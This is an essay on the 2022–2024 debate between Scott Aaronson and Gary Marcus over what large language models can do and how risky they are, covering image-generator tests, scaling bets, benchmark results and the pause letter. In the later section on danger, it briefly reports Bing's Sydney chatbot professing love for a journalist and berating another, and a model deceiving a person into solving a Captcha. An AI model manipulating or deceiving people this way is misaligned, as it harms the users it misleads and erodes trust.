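# Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus on the limits and risks of large language models, 2022–2024

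## Who are Scott Aaronson and Gary Marcus, and what did they test together?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued publicly from 2022 to 2024 about what large language models can do, where they fail and how dangerous they are. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and OpenAI's GPT series is the best-known family. Their exchange consists of one joint paper, some group emails that Aaronson reported on his blog Shtetl-Optimized, and a series of posts. They never held a formal debate. Some of the posts name the other man, while others only attack a view that he may or may not hold.

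The paper that Aaronson and Marcus coauthored in spring 2022 is the firmest evidence of what they agreed on. It is about DALL-E 2, which is an image generator, not an LLM.

### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson works on quantum computers and on computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. He taught at MIT before moving to Texas and wrote *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), according to the Simons Foundation's profile *Scott Aaronson, Ph.D*. He now holds a chair of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin and directs its Quantum Information Center.

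Aaronson began his PhD in artificial intelligence but left the field for quantum computing. He knew the arguments about AI risk for about fifteen years but kept away from them because, as he wrote in his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, he could not see what anyone was supposed to do about the risk yet. GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 changed his mind. He had not expected models this good by 2022, and he thought that a scientist surprised like this should revise his views instead of looking for "clever reasons why it doesn't matter or doesn't count".

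In the same post, Aaronson announced that he was taking leave to work at OpenAI. He had told his blog's readers that only a concrete, answerable technical question could draw him into AI safety. Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI, saw this and wrote to ask if he was serious. Aaronson planned to spend a year, working mostly from Texas, on the theory of AI safety, or how to get an AI system to do what people want and not do what they don't want. One possible project was to study how well a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. Complexity theorists have studied related questions for decades, since checking a solution can be far easier than finding it.

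Aaronson's homepage says he was on leave at OpenAI for the academic years 2022–23 and 2023–24. In May 2024 he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the leave would end that summer and that OpenAI was splitting up the Superalignment team, to which he belonged. He worked partly on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI-written text. The job matters for judging what he wrote about AI from mid-2022 on. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he conceded at the start that he could not prove OpenAI wanted more from him than his name. In 2024 he said that he held no equity because he was a temporary contractor.

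### Gary Marcus and the terms of the dispute

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU) and founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought, according to Big Think's profile *Gary Marcus*. He wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, an NYU computer scientist. Marcus was already criticizing neural networks in his dissertation, which argued against a claim their advocates made in the 1980s, that the networks could explain why children say "goed" for "went" without assuming that the child follows any rule.

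Marcus set out his position in March 2022 in an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which contains most of the terms used in the later exchange. Deep learning means training neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, without hand-written rules. Such a network does well on cases that resemble its examples. Marcus's phone found a rabbit photo that he had never labelled because it looked like other rabbit photos, and a miss would have harmed nobody. Errors on the road are more dangerous, and he reported that a Tesla in self-driving mode had failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the street, a scene unlike those in its training data.

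Symbolic methods compute with explicit rules, variables and stored facts. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a symbolic program returns 14, and the same rule works for a value of y that nobody has tried before. Marcus granted that purely symbolic systems had done badly at recognising images and speech, and he argued for "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine symbolic methods with neural networks. Part of his evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. This was only one contest in one old game, but it suits his argument because memorising earlier dungeons does not help.

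Scaling means making models better by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data and computing power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, though people dispute the definition. The group emails of June 2022, which Aaronson (2022) described in *Archive for June, 2022*, were about whether scaling alone leads to AGI.

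Marcus's doubts about scaling rest largely on two further ideas, world models and compositionality. A world model is an internal representation of things and how they behave, as opposed to statistics about text. Anyone who has one knows that a cup full of holes will leak. Compositionality is the way a phrase's meaning depends on its parts and their arrangement. For example, "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words but describe different scenes. Image generators are convenient for testing compositionality because anyone can see which cube is on top.

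### Fourteen captions for DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 makes images from written captions. In spring 2022 OpenAI decided who could use it, and it had not given Marcus access. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote only that "one of us" had recently received access. Davis dates the paper to April in *Reports on Informal Experiments*. Two months later, Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that Aaronson had shared his access.

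Marcus said that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, promised him access to GPT-3 in 2020 but never followed up, and did not reply when Marcus asked about DALL-E 2. He said a Google researcher also did not answer a similar request about Google's image generator, Imagen. Marcus called all this scandalous. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did have access to OpenAI's tools, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that the reported refusal "boggles me". The lack of access also affected the research. Marcus and Davis did not want to impose on Aaronson, so they stopped at fourteen captions, and Marcus admitted that such a small sample gives "a pretty good hunch" at best.

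The authors wrote the captions to test what they suspected were DALL-E 2's weak points. They ran it at its default settings, which gave ten images per caption, and judged the images themselves. Five of the fourteen captions produced at least one fully correct image, but no caption produced ten.

Five is a slightly generous count. Marcus and colleagues do not list the five captions, and in their comments they accept only three without reservation: those about two flowered basketballs, an elephant behind a tree, and a couple in the rain. The other two must be captions for which they had some reservation about even the best image. On the most lenient count, about a dozen of the 140 images were right, and half of those showed the couple in the rain.

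One caption described a red ball on a blue pyramid, with the pyramid behind a car and the car above a toaster. None of the images correctly combined the four objects, two colours and three spatial relations. Across the test, DALL-E 2 handled objects much better than relations. When a caption named two or three things, nearly all of them appeared, and a requested colour usually appeared somewhere, though not always on the right object. OpenAI's researchers had already reported that it had trouble with a red cube on a blue cube. Aaronson and Marcus also pointed to CLIP, the component that links captions to images. In an earlier test of compositional reasoning, neither CLIP nor any other model did significantly better than chance.

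All ten of DALL-E 2's images for "a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring" showed pieces of pear, and eight had them in a ring. One image had seven pieces, although the authors thought they could hardly have come from a single pear. Another showed one believable pear in eight pieces. One image in ten could easily have seven pieces by chance, so this is weak evidence that DALL-E 2 could count to seven.

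The prompt described a couple in formal evening dress on their way home in the rain "with no umbrellas". Six of the ten images were right. Two put the couple under an umbrella, one seemed to be set indoors, and one left it unclear whether rain was still falling. OpenAI did not let users publish photographic images of people who might be recognisable, so the authors asked again for an oil painting. Five images were right and five had umbrellas. A third run, whose exact wording they forgot to record, gave two right and eight with umbrellas. In total, 13 of the 30 images were right, but the number fell from six to two under nearly the same wording, so no single set of ten is a reliable measure. The kind of error is more informative than the rate, because every wrong image in the second and third runs included umbrellas despite the word "no".

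Marcus and colleagues argued that whether such results count as success depends on the use. A graphic artist picks one image out of ten or a hundred, so only the best one matters. For AI that people are to trust in safety-critical work, "a much higher standard must be applied". To compare these standards, suppose each image independently has a chance p of being right. The chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − (1 − p)^10, and the chance that all ten are right is p^10. With p = 0.5, roughly the rate for the couple in the rain, the artist finds a usable picture 99.9% of the time, while all ten are right about once in a thousand attempts. To get all ten right even half the time, p has to reach 0.93.

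Aaronson and Marcus could both sign the paper despite their different expectations. It calls the visual quality "stunning", but it also responds to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had greeted DALL-E 2 with a tweet that AGI was going to be wild. The paper says it is reasonable to question whether the system was progress towards common sense, comprehension and reliability. Aaronson could agree with that, as he still wrote in June that such systems "clearly aren't AGIs", though he was shaken that they were already powerful enough to make worrying about AGI prudent. Marcus focused on the errors. That same month, he attributed the failures of GPT-3 and its successors to the lack of a model of the world, and he saw "zero qualitative change" from one generation to the next. Fourteen captions cannot settle their disagreement about the trend, because they measure only one system at one moment.

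### How image generators do now

In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter $100 that by June 2025 the best image generator would handle captions of this kind, as he recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The five prompts included a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one image in ten was correct in every detail. The best systems met that standard for none of the prompts in June 2022, one that September, two in January 2024 and, by Alexander's own grading, three in December 2024. On June 1, 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, each on the first try.

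In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. He objected that the five prompts had been public for three years and that a developer can train a model on examples made to fit known prompts. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had done so. But GPT-4o failed four times in a row on his new scene of five figures in a line, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and Alexander himself reported a long prompt that the model could not get quite right.

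Davis's retest is more useful than Aaronson's or Marcus's examples because he had used the same prompts before. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave GPT-4o seventeen prompts that were first tried on DALL-E 2 in autumn 2022. It had three attempts at each, and Davis explained the mistake after each failure. ChatGPT had failed on eleven of the prompts in November 2024, but failed on only four in July 2025. It could now draw a violin with no bridge, but not a bicycle with no wheels and an intact chain.

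By 2026 the older tests were no longer very difficult. In April, Willison (2026) shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. Marcus had used the title *Horse Rides Astronaut* for a 2022 essay about the failings of such systems. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) noted in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, a widely used test from 2023, had risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. They assembled 801 much harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in only 23.9% of the tasks they could score.

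Image generators still often fail at counting. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, tested four commercial generators on 48 difficult prompts. The top two scored above 80 out of 100, with partial credit, and lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes. The researchers, who work at a data company, blame the systems' design. They say no part of these systems represents "exactly four" as a separate fact, so the number has to emerge from a continuous mapping between text and pixels.

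A program avoids this problem by placing objects by coordinates and counting them in a loop. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write code that draws the picture. The resulting pictures met every requirement in 40.5% of tasks, well ahead of any image generator, but were less attractive. This fits Marcus's case for combining neural networks with symbols fairly well, although he did not foresee that the network would write the symbolic part itself.

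Negation remains a separate weakness for image models. *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, pairs positive and negated prompts of equal complexity. In its test of 211,200 images, nine of eleven model set-ups scored lower on a single negated statement than on a single positive one.

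## Are the mistakes of language models evidence of a lasting limit?

Marcus and Davis tested language models by asking them about everyday situations and publishing the answers that no sensible adult would give. In June 2022 Scott Alexander noticed that newer GPT models no longer made most of the mistakes on Marcus's older lists, and he predicted that DALL-E 2's flaws would disappear in the same way. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought they still lacked a world model, which he considered the cause of the errors, so he and Davis could go on finding new ones.

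Marcus offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would need only a day to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning, provided that it was basically the same kind of system with more data. Alexander, who quoted the offer in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, turned it down because he also expected them to succeed. He and Marcus disagreed about whether one model's mistakes can be used to predict what a much larger model will be unable to do.

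### The bets between Alexander and Marcus

Alexander argued partly by extrapolation. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and GPT-3 reasoned noticeably better. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a number he called irresponsible, which would make GPT-3 a thousand times too small. He supposed that GPT-2 solved 20% of all the reasoning problems people might be asked and GPT-3 solved 40%, and asked why a later GPT should not solve 100%. He made up these percentages, and many different curves would fit two data points. If every hundredfold increase in size added the same 20 points, a model with 100 trillion parameters would get 70%, and reaching 100% would require a model a thousand times larger than that.

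Alexander's other argument, which does not depend on the curve, compares GPT-3 with a child. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but nobody infers from such a score that five-year-olds lack some component that adults have, only that they do the same thing less well. Alexander suspected that world models also develop gradually, out of pattern matching, as a brain or a network gets bigger. He was close to 50-50 on whether that was true, and he complained that Marcus treated the question as settled.

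In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus denied ever claiming proof. He argued that scaling had received more money than all but a handful of projects in history, so its failures were evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He also cited BIG-bench, a new collection of tests. Larger models improved on some of its measures but not others, and its 442 authors concluded that progress would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone".

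Alexander had listed five predictions with probabilities, and Marcus agreed to bet on the last two, which concern the first system that most people agree to call AGI. Alexander gave a 66% chance that it will descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without anyone deliberately adding symbolic systems of the sort Marcus favours. He gave a 40% chance that it will descend from that kind of deep learning without a further paradigm shift. Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that it will have to include symbols at 80%.

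Aaronson remarked soon afterwards that Alexander's and Marcus's probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. That is fair for the paradigm shift. Alexander's 40% leaves about 60% for one, so both men thought it more likely than not. It is wrong for symbols, because Marcus would have given odds of four to one on them, while Alexander's figures leave them at most 34%, or about two to one against. Aaronson also described the bets as being about what will be possible by 2030, but the bets on the paradigm shift and symbols have no date.

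A bet with a deadline would have been more useful. Alexander estimated a 66% chance that, before 2030, there would be a language model based on deep learning that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as the test. Marcus objected that "deep learning based" would also cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms.

Aaronson pressed Marcus to name tasks that GPT-3 does badly and that GPT-10 would still do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could read whole novels and watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters, and say when to laugh. This is a real commitment, but it would be hard to hold him to it, because a company that wants a better product has no reason to build a GPT-10 that is only bigger.

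### What Aaronson expected in 2022

Aaronson argued about this by email with Marcus, Davis, Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The emails are public only through Aaronson's summary in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a blog post that also contains an exchange of essays with Pinker. By his account, Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Hofstadter were struck more by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were struck more by its abilities. Hofstadter did not fit neatly into the first group, because he was also terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

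Aaronson joked that the two camps agreed on the facts and disagreed about which to put last. One side granted that GPT-3 was mind-boggling and had refuted confident predictions, but said that in the end it only predicted text, would go along with any absurd premise and did not model the world as people do. The other side granted all of that but said in the end it was mind-boggling. Aaronson thus accepted Marcus's description of GPT-3 but rejected the forecast Marcus drew from it.

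Aaronson compared two ways of reacting to COVID to explain how people could differ so much over the same facts. In "February 2020 mode", people see that a naive extrapolation leads to an absurd conclusion and look for the error. In "March 2020 mode", they decide that the extrapolation is right and ask why nobody prepared earlier. He thought February mode was often better, at least for outsiders, and gave the Y2K computer bug as an example. He placed himself at about February 26. The comparison explains why a single striking example can move a reasonable person from one mode to the other, but it isn't evidence that AI resembles COVID more than Y2K.

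Pinker separated the cognitive science question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether scaling will produce better AI. Much of the later quarrel lacked this distinction. He thought the errors that Marcus and Davis collected bore mainly on the first question, as did the fact that GPT-3 trained on half a trillion words while a child speaks quite well after three years. An aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings, so a model could fail as a theory of the human mind and still perform its tasks. On the engineering question, Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, for the reasons Marcus and Davis gave.

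Aaronson expected the engineering question to be much clearer by 2030. He wrote that people would know by then whether larger and modified language models could represent the world and themselves, reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, and perhaps even produce original mathematical proofs and scientific hypotheses. He did not predict that they would. In the comments on his post, he said that people had produced only so much text and that GPT-3 had already used most of what was on the internet. Original mathematics would therefore probably need new ideas for training with less data, perhaps a kind of self-training like that of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself. He left open whether this would be a tweak or a paradigm shift, which puts him closer to Marcus than the division into two camps suggests.

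He also admitted that he had utterly failed to predict the success of deep learning. He had once thought it stupid to expect human-level AI to emerge when computers became fast enough.

In the comments, Davis challenged a different assumption, Aaronson's claim that an AI that thought like Einstein, but a thousand times faster, would clearly count as superintelligent. Davis replied that a mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would write thousands of mediocre papers, and that nobody could be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have found. Aaronson answered that one could speed up a whole community of great thinkers. Neither point bears directly on scaling, because a larger model is not necessarily the same model running faster.

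Later in the thread, Aaronson had GPT-3 write replies in his own name and in the names of several commenters, including Davis. The replies were fluent and polite. GPT-3 wrote in Aaronson's name that AI would never create anything new worth reading, although Aaronson himself had written much earlier in the thread that he did not know whether it would. He rated the replies as roughly what an eager-to-please high-school senior without firm convictions would write.

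### Does a right answer show understanding?

The argument became angrier in March 2023, after the linguist Noam Chomsky co-wrote a New York Times article dismissing ChatGPT. Aaronson called the article "self-certain, hostile, and smug" on his blog. Marcus replied in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky* that the description fitted Aaronson's own essay.

Marcus also pointed out that Aaronson had written as if Chomsky had spent his career trying and failing to build AI, when Chomsky had been trying to find out how people acquire language. Aaronson corrected his post. The mistake was serious because it conflated the two questions that Pinker had separated nine months before. If Chomsky never set out to build a talking machine, a company's success in building one does not refute him. But the correction is irrelevant to how capable ChatGPT was or might become.

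Marcus's main argument, reprinted in the same post, was a reply to two machine-learning researchers, Tom Dietterich and Geoffrey Hinton. Dietterich had said that ChatGPT's understanding came in patches. Marcus asked whether a broken clock that is right twice a day has patches of understanding of time. He argued that correct behaviour can come about in many ways, so psychologists learn how a mind works by studying its errors and how it copes with unfamiliar cases. His example was Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, which could do two-digit arithmetic but failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers. Marcus thought the simplest explanation was that Minerva matched patterns against stored examples, which are plentiful for small numbers, and had no grasp of what multiplication is.

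Marcus's example of a stopped clock shows that a right answer alone proves little, but it is too strong as a comparison with ChatGPT. A stopped clock gives the same time whatever the hour, while a language model's answers change with the question and are right far more often than chance would allow. Errors also prove little. Hinton mentioned that ChatGPT had said the rear left side of a cat has four legs, and that a young man with a learning disability had given the same answer. Nobody would conclude from this that the young man understands nothing. Marcus agreed that people can understand some things and not others, but said that this did not answer his question about the clock.

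Aaronson gave a different explanation for failures like Minerva's, though he was not writing about Minerva or to Marcus. In *On overexcitable children*, he mocked critics of AI by imagining parents who tell their children not to gawk at the Wright brothers' aeroplane. A reader asked him to discuss computational complexity instead, and in particular how much computation a language model can do in response to a prompt.

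GPT is a transformer, a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then outputs the next token, a word or part of one. The network's width and depth limit how much computation it can do in each pass, however hard the problem is. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products plus carrying, so two-digit numbers need four products and four-digit numbers need sixteen. At some length the calculation no longer fits into one pass. Aaronson therefore found it unsurprising that transformers struggle with long arithmetic when they have to answer immediately.

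If the model writes out its working, each pass only has to do a small step and can use the earlier steps as input. Aaronson compared this to a pupil who does better when the teacher insists on seeing the work. The limit is then the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account, which was between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens for the versions of GPT-4 and its predecessors at that time. A simple program that stores and fetches text would remove this limit too, and the model could then in principle carry out any computation. Aaronson pointed out that computers could already do that in the late 1940s.

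A system that has the right procedure for multiplication and a system that has only stored examples can both fail as the numbers get longer. Minerva's failure therefore does not show which kind of system it is, and Marcus did not say whether it had written out its working. A better test would make the model show every step on numbers it is unlikely to have seen. Aaronson's argument is also incomplete, because a network that could carry out a procedure may never learn it in training. Even a network that learns the procedure may be unreliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, a calculation of a hundred steps will be right only about 37% of the time.

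This dispute came from a disagreement about method. Chomsky and Marcus thought engineers would be missing something essential until someone knew how people acquire language. Aaronson thought the deepest lesson of seventy years of AI was the opposite. He wrote that if a machine ever understands something, it will be because people gave it a general rule for learning and a great many examples, not because they first worked out what understanding is. He could point to a recent success. The economist Bryan Caplan had bet that no AI would get A's on his exams before 2029. ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, and three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, which Caplan had published after GPT-4's training data ended.

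### Testing GPT-4 with symbolic tools

That summer Aaronson and Davis tested GPT-4 with plug-ins, which OpenAI now let it use. One connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does symbolic mathematics and looks up scientific data. Another, Code Interpreter, let it write and run Python programs. The test bears on Marcus's own proposal. He had said in 2022 that he would consider it a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system, and would feel vindicated if the other components were symbolic.

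For *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023), Davis and Aaronson wrote 105 new problems in mathematics and science before either had tried the plug-ins. Davis supplied 32 rather tedious numerical problems, such as finding the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega, and 53 that need no calculation. Aaronson supplied 20 numerical problems that someone might want answered, such as finding the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible modulo 2. With either plug-in, GPT-4 correctly answered that this probability is about 0.289. Davis and Aaronson graded all the output by hand.

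With either plug-in, GPT-4 solved around 70% of Aaronson's problems and under a third of Davis's numerical ones. On the problems without calculation, it did only moderately better than guessing, which would have scored 22.6 out of 53. It did best on problems that a single formula could solve and badly on those that a person would solve by picturing the scene. For example, with both plug-ins it said that two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan cannot live 100 miles apart, although they can because the lake is long.

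Many failures occurred in the interaction between GPT-4 and its tools. It called Wolfram Alpha forty times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without help. In another problem, it received an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits in the numerator and denominator, and did not request a decimal. When Code Interpreter was available, GPT-4 calculated compound interest without using it and got the wrong answer. Some results were better than expected, including a solution more elegant than Davis's.

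This is a mixed result for Marcus's programme. However exact Wolfram Alpha is, the language model still has to interpret the question, decide when to use the tool and interpret the reply. Davis and Aaronson were confident that the plug-ins helped, but they did not measure by how much, since they ran few tests on GPT-4 alone. They also wrote that even a perfect score on such a small test set would not show that a system "understands" the subject, so Aaronson had endorsed an argument very similar to Marcus's about the clock.

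A year later Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had withdrawn the plug-ins by then, so it had no access to Wolfram Alpha. The scores that Davis (2024) reported in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* are far higher:

| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
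|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Davis, no calculation (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Aaronson, numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

The scoring in the last column is a little generous. Davis describes faults in two numerical answers that he did not count as wrong, and he lists six failures among the problems without calculation but counts five. He also asked o1-preview only three of twelve questions about whether three cities lie in clockwise order. It answered those three correctly and had found a formula that would work for the rest, so he credited it with the other nine. The answers had been online for a year, though Davis doubted that this mattered much.

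That formula illustrates Marcus's question about what lies behind a right answer. The model treated latitude and longitude as points on a flat map and computed a signed area. This works for cities in the Americas, but Davis pointed out that it should fail for a trip from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back, which crosses the edge of the map. He did not run that test. The model's actual errors were mostly spatial. For example, it gave an astronaut on the far side of the moon the same view of an eclipse as one on the near side, although the moon would block the view from the far side. Even so, Davis compared its overall performance to that of a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia.

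### Proofs and unreliable work in 2026

In 2022 Aaronson mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, when he described AIs that the future would belong to more than it would to us. An AI-assisted proof settled the hypothesis in November 2026. A month earlier, an OpenAI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), and a computer had checked its proof line by line.

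This answers one item on Aaronson's list, since language models can now help produce first-rate original proofs. The comparison to a stopped clock is no longer useful, because nobody gets a long proof right by luck and there was no earlier proof to copy. These proofs do not show that scaling alone was enough, because AI companies now also train their models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers and run them as agents that use tools. Aaronson had expected original mathematics to need new training ideas, and Marcus's forecast about a merely bigger GPT-3 remains untested.

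Reliability has lagged behind. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. A trick question about a cat's legs would not have revealed these weaknesses, and Epoch AI had to grade the work by hand.

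## Can a language model be both unintelligent and dangerous?

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its search engine Bing. The chat mode ran on OpenAI's GPT and was code-named Sydney. In a conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, Sydney declared its love for him and explained why his wife could not love him in the same way. It also berated a Washington Post reporter when he said he would publish their exchange. Marcus asked what Microsoft had known and when. Aaronson made fun of the question in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of 22 February, because he associated it with chemical spills and political corruption, not with "a cheeky, back-talking chatbot".

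Marcus was more concerned about Microsoft than about its chatbot, Sydney. In a post that spring, he wrote that he had been sure Microsoft would withdraw Sydney after the conversation with Roose. Microsoft instead limited the length of conversations and announced on television that it had solved the problems within 24 hours, although people could still easily get misinformation out of Bing. Marcus's worry about AI had risen in a year from 6 to 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and he attributed this more to people's behavior than to the technology. Sydney had done little damage, but Microsoft's response was fair evidence of how it might handle a more serious fault.

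### Aaronson's charge of inconsistency

Aaronson could understand wanting to shut GPT down because it works too well and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more impressive. He found it harder to understand people who called GPT a defective, overhyped product that lacked common sense and also wanted it shut down immediately. He suspected these critics of contempt for ordinary users, who they assumed would be fooled by GPT even though experts were not.

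One of Aaronson's commenters replied that the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had stopped accepting submissions because people were flooding it with terrible stories written by GPT and similar models. The stories fooled nobody, but there were too many of them. The harm was small, and it came from models that were bad at writing fiction. The example fits neither the charge of inconsistency nor the charge of contempt.

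Aaronson argued for keeping GPT partly because a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had caused no deaths. He feared that the public would stop listening to warnings if experts called every rude or wrong reply a dangerous failure. He wanted to keep such terms for cases where a model actually harms someone or helps with propaganda, cheating or fraud, which include much of what worried Marcus.

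In a thought experiment, Aaronson wrote that his great curiosity might lead him to accept up to a 2% risk of existential catastrophe if humanity would then learn the answers to all its greatest questions. He was not estimating the risk from AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

Five weeks later the argument became more pointed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the pause letter, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had over 1,100 signatories by 29 March, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Marcus and Davis were among them. Aaronson was then on leave at OpenAI, which he took to be the letter's main target, but he said that he was answering strictly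 for himself. On 30 March Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to the signatories:

1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the Internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. Were you ridiculing GPT until last week as an unimpressive parrot without common sense? If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, shouldn't GPT-5 be smarter and therefore safer, so that scaling ought to go as fast as possible? And if GPT-4 is too smart, why can't you say so?

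Aaronson thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had just called in TIME for a complete shutdown, could answer all four. Yudkowsky expected AI to become to humans what humans are to orangutans, and GPT-4 terrified him because it was so impressive.

The middle two questions have less drastic answers. An academic friend told Aaronson that he had signed because researchers had only begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT when GPT-4 made them obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough to get papers into conferences, but the friend had described a real problem. On the third question, a commenter mentioned the moratorium on genetic engineering that began in 1974, during which scientists worked on safety and drew up guidelines. The restrictions were later relaxed. The example shows that a precautionary pause can end, although genetic engineering, unlike ChatGPT,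 did not already have a hundred million users.

In the post, Aaronson named Marcus only in a list of signatories and addressed the fourth question to unnamed critics. But in the comments, he gave Marcus as an example of a signatory who still doubted that AI was making much progress. He wrote that people who find GPT both unimpressive and terrifying invite the suspicion that they hate what its success does to their worldview. He admitted that the two opinions could logically be reconciled, but he found attempts to do so strained. He argued that if people feared GPT would sway elections or design a supervirus, those would be impressive achievements.

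### Marcus's answer

Marcus did not reply in the 199 comments on that post, but he had already published an answer in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, just before the letter became public. He wrote that he still didn't think LLMs had much to do with AGI. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that a great many people use and that companies connect to other software. He thought that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world, because the amount of damage depends less on intelligence than on power, and power often comes down to access.

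Marcus's examples were more ordinary. The start-up Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. OpenAI had reported that a model could trick a person into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The European police agency Europol had warned that criminals could use language models to write more convincing fraudulent messages, faster and in larger numbers.

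A few days later, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus repeated that his opinion of LLMs had not changed. He thought they were unreliable and far from AGI, but could still do great damage to society when companies released them so quickly and with so little regulation. This refutes the accusation that he had suddenly switched from ridiculing LLMs to being terrified of them.

Aaronson's objection is stronger for some harms than for others, because different harms require different abilities. A fraudulent message only has to be fluent, so a model that invents facts can still write one. If the message fools one reader in ten thousand, a criminal who sends a million copies finds a hundred victims. But Marcus also suggested that terrorism with the help of LLMs might lead to nuclear war or to the release of pathogens worse than COVID, and said that nobody had any idea how likely this was. Aaronson's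 objection is much stronger here. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs correct instructions, so an unreliable model is less dangerous for this purpose than a reliable one.

Aaronson also had some reason to be confused by Marcus's signature. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them, and Marcus thought it exaggerated how close AGI was. He wrote that he "held [his] nose" on that point. He first saw the letter after about thirty prominent people had signed it, he did not expect a moratorium to happen, and he signed because he wanted a coalition. The linguist Emily Bender, another well-known critic of LLMs, refused to sign partly because she thought the letter conceded too much to fantasies of superintelligence. Marcus's posts are consistent, but his signature alone gave the wrong idea of what he feared.

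In December 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton made a similar charge against Marcus, writing that it was fun to call AI fake and say that it "sucks", but that the evidence increasingly showed it to be real and dangerous. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called this a false dichotomy, because a system that is blind to facts can produce propaganda, and an army might choose its targets with a system that makes things up.

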